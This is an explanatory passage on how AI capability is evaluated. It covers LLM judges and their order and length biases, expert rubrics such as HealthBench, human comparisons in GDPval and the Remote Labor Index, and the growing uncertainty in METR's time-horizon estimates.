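In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read two replies to the same open question and pick the better one. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66 and 63 percent. GPT-4 could therefore stand in for an expert about as well as a second expert could, although experts often disagree.

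Zheng and colleagues also found that judges respond to things that have nothing to do with quality:

- **Order.** They showed GPT-4 pairs of similar replies in both orders, and in 30 percent of cases it preferred whichever came first.
- **Length.** They padded replies by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version more than 90 percent of the time, GPT-4 about 9 percent.

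An evaluator can correct for order by running each comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer reply is sometimes better. Kadam's review warns that the same bias can distort model judges' scores for readable code.

Researchers can also test a judge for a bias they suspect, as Lee and colleagues did when they had their judge rate the models' writing again with the LaTeX markup removed. Each such check can rule out one bias.

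It is less certain that current models can judge difficult subjects. In November 2026, METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that cannot recognise a good argument is a weak validator for tasks that ask for one.

### Expert rubrics

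A rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions. It lists criteria that a grader can mark as met or not met. For the question about Acme's sales, an expert might write:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Separates the effect of prices from the effect of order sizes | +5 |
| Compares the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier | +3 |
| States a cause that the data cannot support | −4 |

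The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total, which is 8 here. A reply that meets the first criterion but also invents a cause earns (5 − 4) / 8, or 12.5 percent.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) uses this method on a large scale. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 different criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks each reply against the relevant ones. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' decisions about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. Checking whether a reply recommends a particular medical test is much easier than judging whether its advice is good, so a judge using an expert's rubric needs less expertise.

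Like unit tests, rubrics cover only what their writers thought of. If Acme bought less because it had opened its own workshop, and the expert who wrote the rubric did not think of that, a model that discovers it gets no credit. Rubrics also take a lot of expert time. Each task in FrontierCode took over 40 hours.

### Comparison by people

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare documents, slides and spreadsheets made by models with work by professionals in the same occupation, without knowing which was which. Two experts gave the same verdict 71 percent of the time, and a model judge matched the experts' verdicts 66 percent of the time. Because verdicts are this noisy, confirming a small difference between two models takes many comparisons.

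The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce finished work. People then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

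The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Poor quality was the most common fault, affecting 45.6 percent of projects, while 17.6 percent had corrupt or unusable files. A validator could have detected those files but not the poor quality.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the freelancer on more than half of the projects.

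### Why capability is getting harder to measure

Models are also improving quickly on work that a program can mark. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

Models are improving so quickly that evaluators run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. When a model solves nearly every task in a set, the estimate of its time horizon depends on the few remaining failures and on the statistical method. Early in 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less (METR, 2026).

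Long tasks also make human completion times uncertain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the times in METR's new set are estimates. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that counting people's failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and that an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single model's horizon.

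Tasks that require judgement are harder still. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers rated none of the designs useful. The best designs are improving, though. METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The set contains only a few of them, which makes it difficult to estimate a trend.

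Results on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to other tasks, because developers can train models directly on work that a program can mark. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was less certain of this.

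OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original set. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 41 and 33 times as high. Employees' requests differ from METR's tasks in more than how easy they are to check, so these ratios do not isolate the effect of judgement.
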